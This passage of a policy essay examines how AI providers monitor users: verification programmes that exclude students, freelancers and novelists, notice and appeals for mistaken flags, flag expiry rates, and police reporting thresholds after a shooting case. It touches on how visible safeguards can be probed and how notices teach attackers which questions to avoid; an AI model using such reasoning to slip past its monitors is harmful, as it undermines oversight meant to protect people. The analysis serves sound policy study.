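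Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its strongest models for internal research. Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that the first version of its biology access would admit a small number of researchers, with the cyber safeguards still in place.

These programmes suit people with employers, and they leave out several of the groups that monitors are most likely to flag:

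- Students can apply to Anthropic as individuals only with a paid plan, and OpenAI rejects anyone under 18. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, which could cover a course on defence. A course that teaches students to break into practice systems would probably need Red Team Access, which Anthropic limits to 75 users and intends for teams whose core work is offensive.
- A freelance penetration tester can get only Defense Access as an individual. Working for clients also needs a separate approval from Anthropic. A small firm can apply for Red Team Access, but it needs a year-old registration and at least two certified testers.
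- An independent virologist has no organisation to apply through.
- Novelists and scholars of false news have no programme at all. Nothing like a contract or a licence proves that somebody is writing a thriller.

People who can't share their data are in a similar position. A tester whose client forbids outside storage may have to choose between keeping to the contract and having access. OpenAI also doesn't offer its programme in every region.

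### Notice, appeal and expiry

Users can't correct a mistaken flag they don't know about, but telling them about every flag also helps attackers. Anthropic gave the risk from attackers as its reason for weakening Fable 5's answers without telling users, a practice it ended after complaints. In a statement reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives.

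Even so, notifying users seems worth the extra flags when the response changes what they get. A log entry or a second check is different because it changes nothing for the user yet, and a notice would mostly teach attackers which questions to avoid. If that log entry later contributes to a suspension, the provider should tell the user about it then.

Appeals are weakest where users might need them most. When Anthropic wrongly reroutes a user, it offers a feedback button. The feedback may improve the classifier but doesn't change the decision. An applicant who fails OpenAI's identity check may get another attempt, but support staff can't override the result or explain what went wrong. OpenAI also removed some Blue members' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access.

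A useful appeal would go to someone who has evidence the monitor lacked. If the same model rereads the same transcript, it will repeat its mistakes, as in the cascade.

Flags also need an expiry date. The benign user from the earlier example has 300 conversations a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a wrong flag. After ten years, the chance of at least three wrong flags is about 19%. If every flag expires after a year, the chance of having at least three on record stays at about 0.05%. Expiry also helps people whose subject triggers the monitor. The virologist with a 1% rate has a 58% chance of having at least three flags on record if they last a year, but only about 4% if they last 90 days.

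The disadvantage of letting flags expire is that a patient attacker can wait. A provider could let ordinary flags expire quickly and keep those a human reviewer has confirmed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states on these pages how long a flag counts against an account. Anthropic says it keeps traffic on its strongest models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases, but that rule covers the text, and a record of the flag might last longer.

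### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations that described gun violence. A human reviewer examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. Staff also debated whether to contact the authorities, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

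O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had not reported the account. Reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's standard for a report. She wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would report the same account if it were discovered today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

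The monitor had already flagged the right person, so a better one would not have changed the outcome. The failure was in the final decision, made by people who could read the conversations. The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police released the attacker's name. It is unknown whether a report in June would have prevented an attack more than seven months later.

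The case is a strong argument for a lower bar for reporting users to the police, but it shows only the error of failing to report a dangerous user. Police visits to innocent people rarely make the news, and O'Leary's letter doesn't include the number of reports or how many proved groundless. A hypothetical service with 100 million users illustrates the size of the trade-off. Ten of the users are planning an attack, and the provider bans 10,000 users for violent conversations, including all ten.

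| Whom the provider reports | Reports | Real attackers | Wrong reports per additional attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who state a target, means and timing | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Users who seem dangerous to a reviewer | 500 | 8 | 119 |
| Everyone banned for violent conversations | 10,000 | 10 | 4,749 |

The second rule finds four more attackers than the first and sends the police to 476 more innocent people. Many people would accept that if a report has a reasonable chance of stopping a mass shooting. The third rule finds only two more attackers than the second and adds 9,498 wrong reports. Police who receive 10,000 tips, of which 10 are real, may stop taking them seriously.

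Wrongly reporting a user to the police can do serious harm. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, reports that the company told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. People in crisis may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to bring the police. OpenAI has promised to direct more of them to local helplines, which does little harm to a user flagged by mistake.

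Loosening the criteria may harm novelists less than expected. A rule that relies on a target, a weapon and a date can flag a thriller writer, whose plot usually contains all three, and miss a real attacker, who may mention none of them. Reviewers therefore need to look at whether the user is writing about a character or about themselves.
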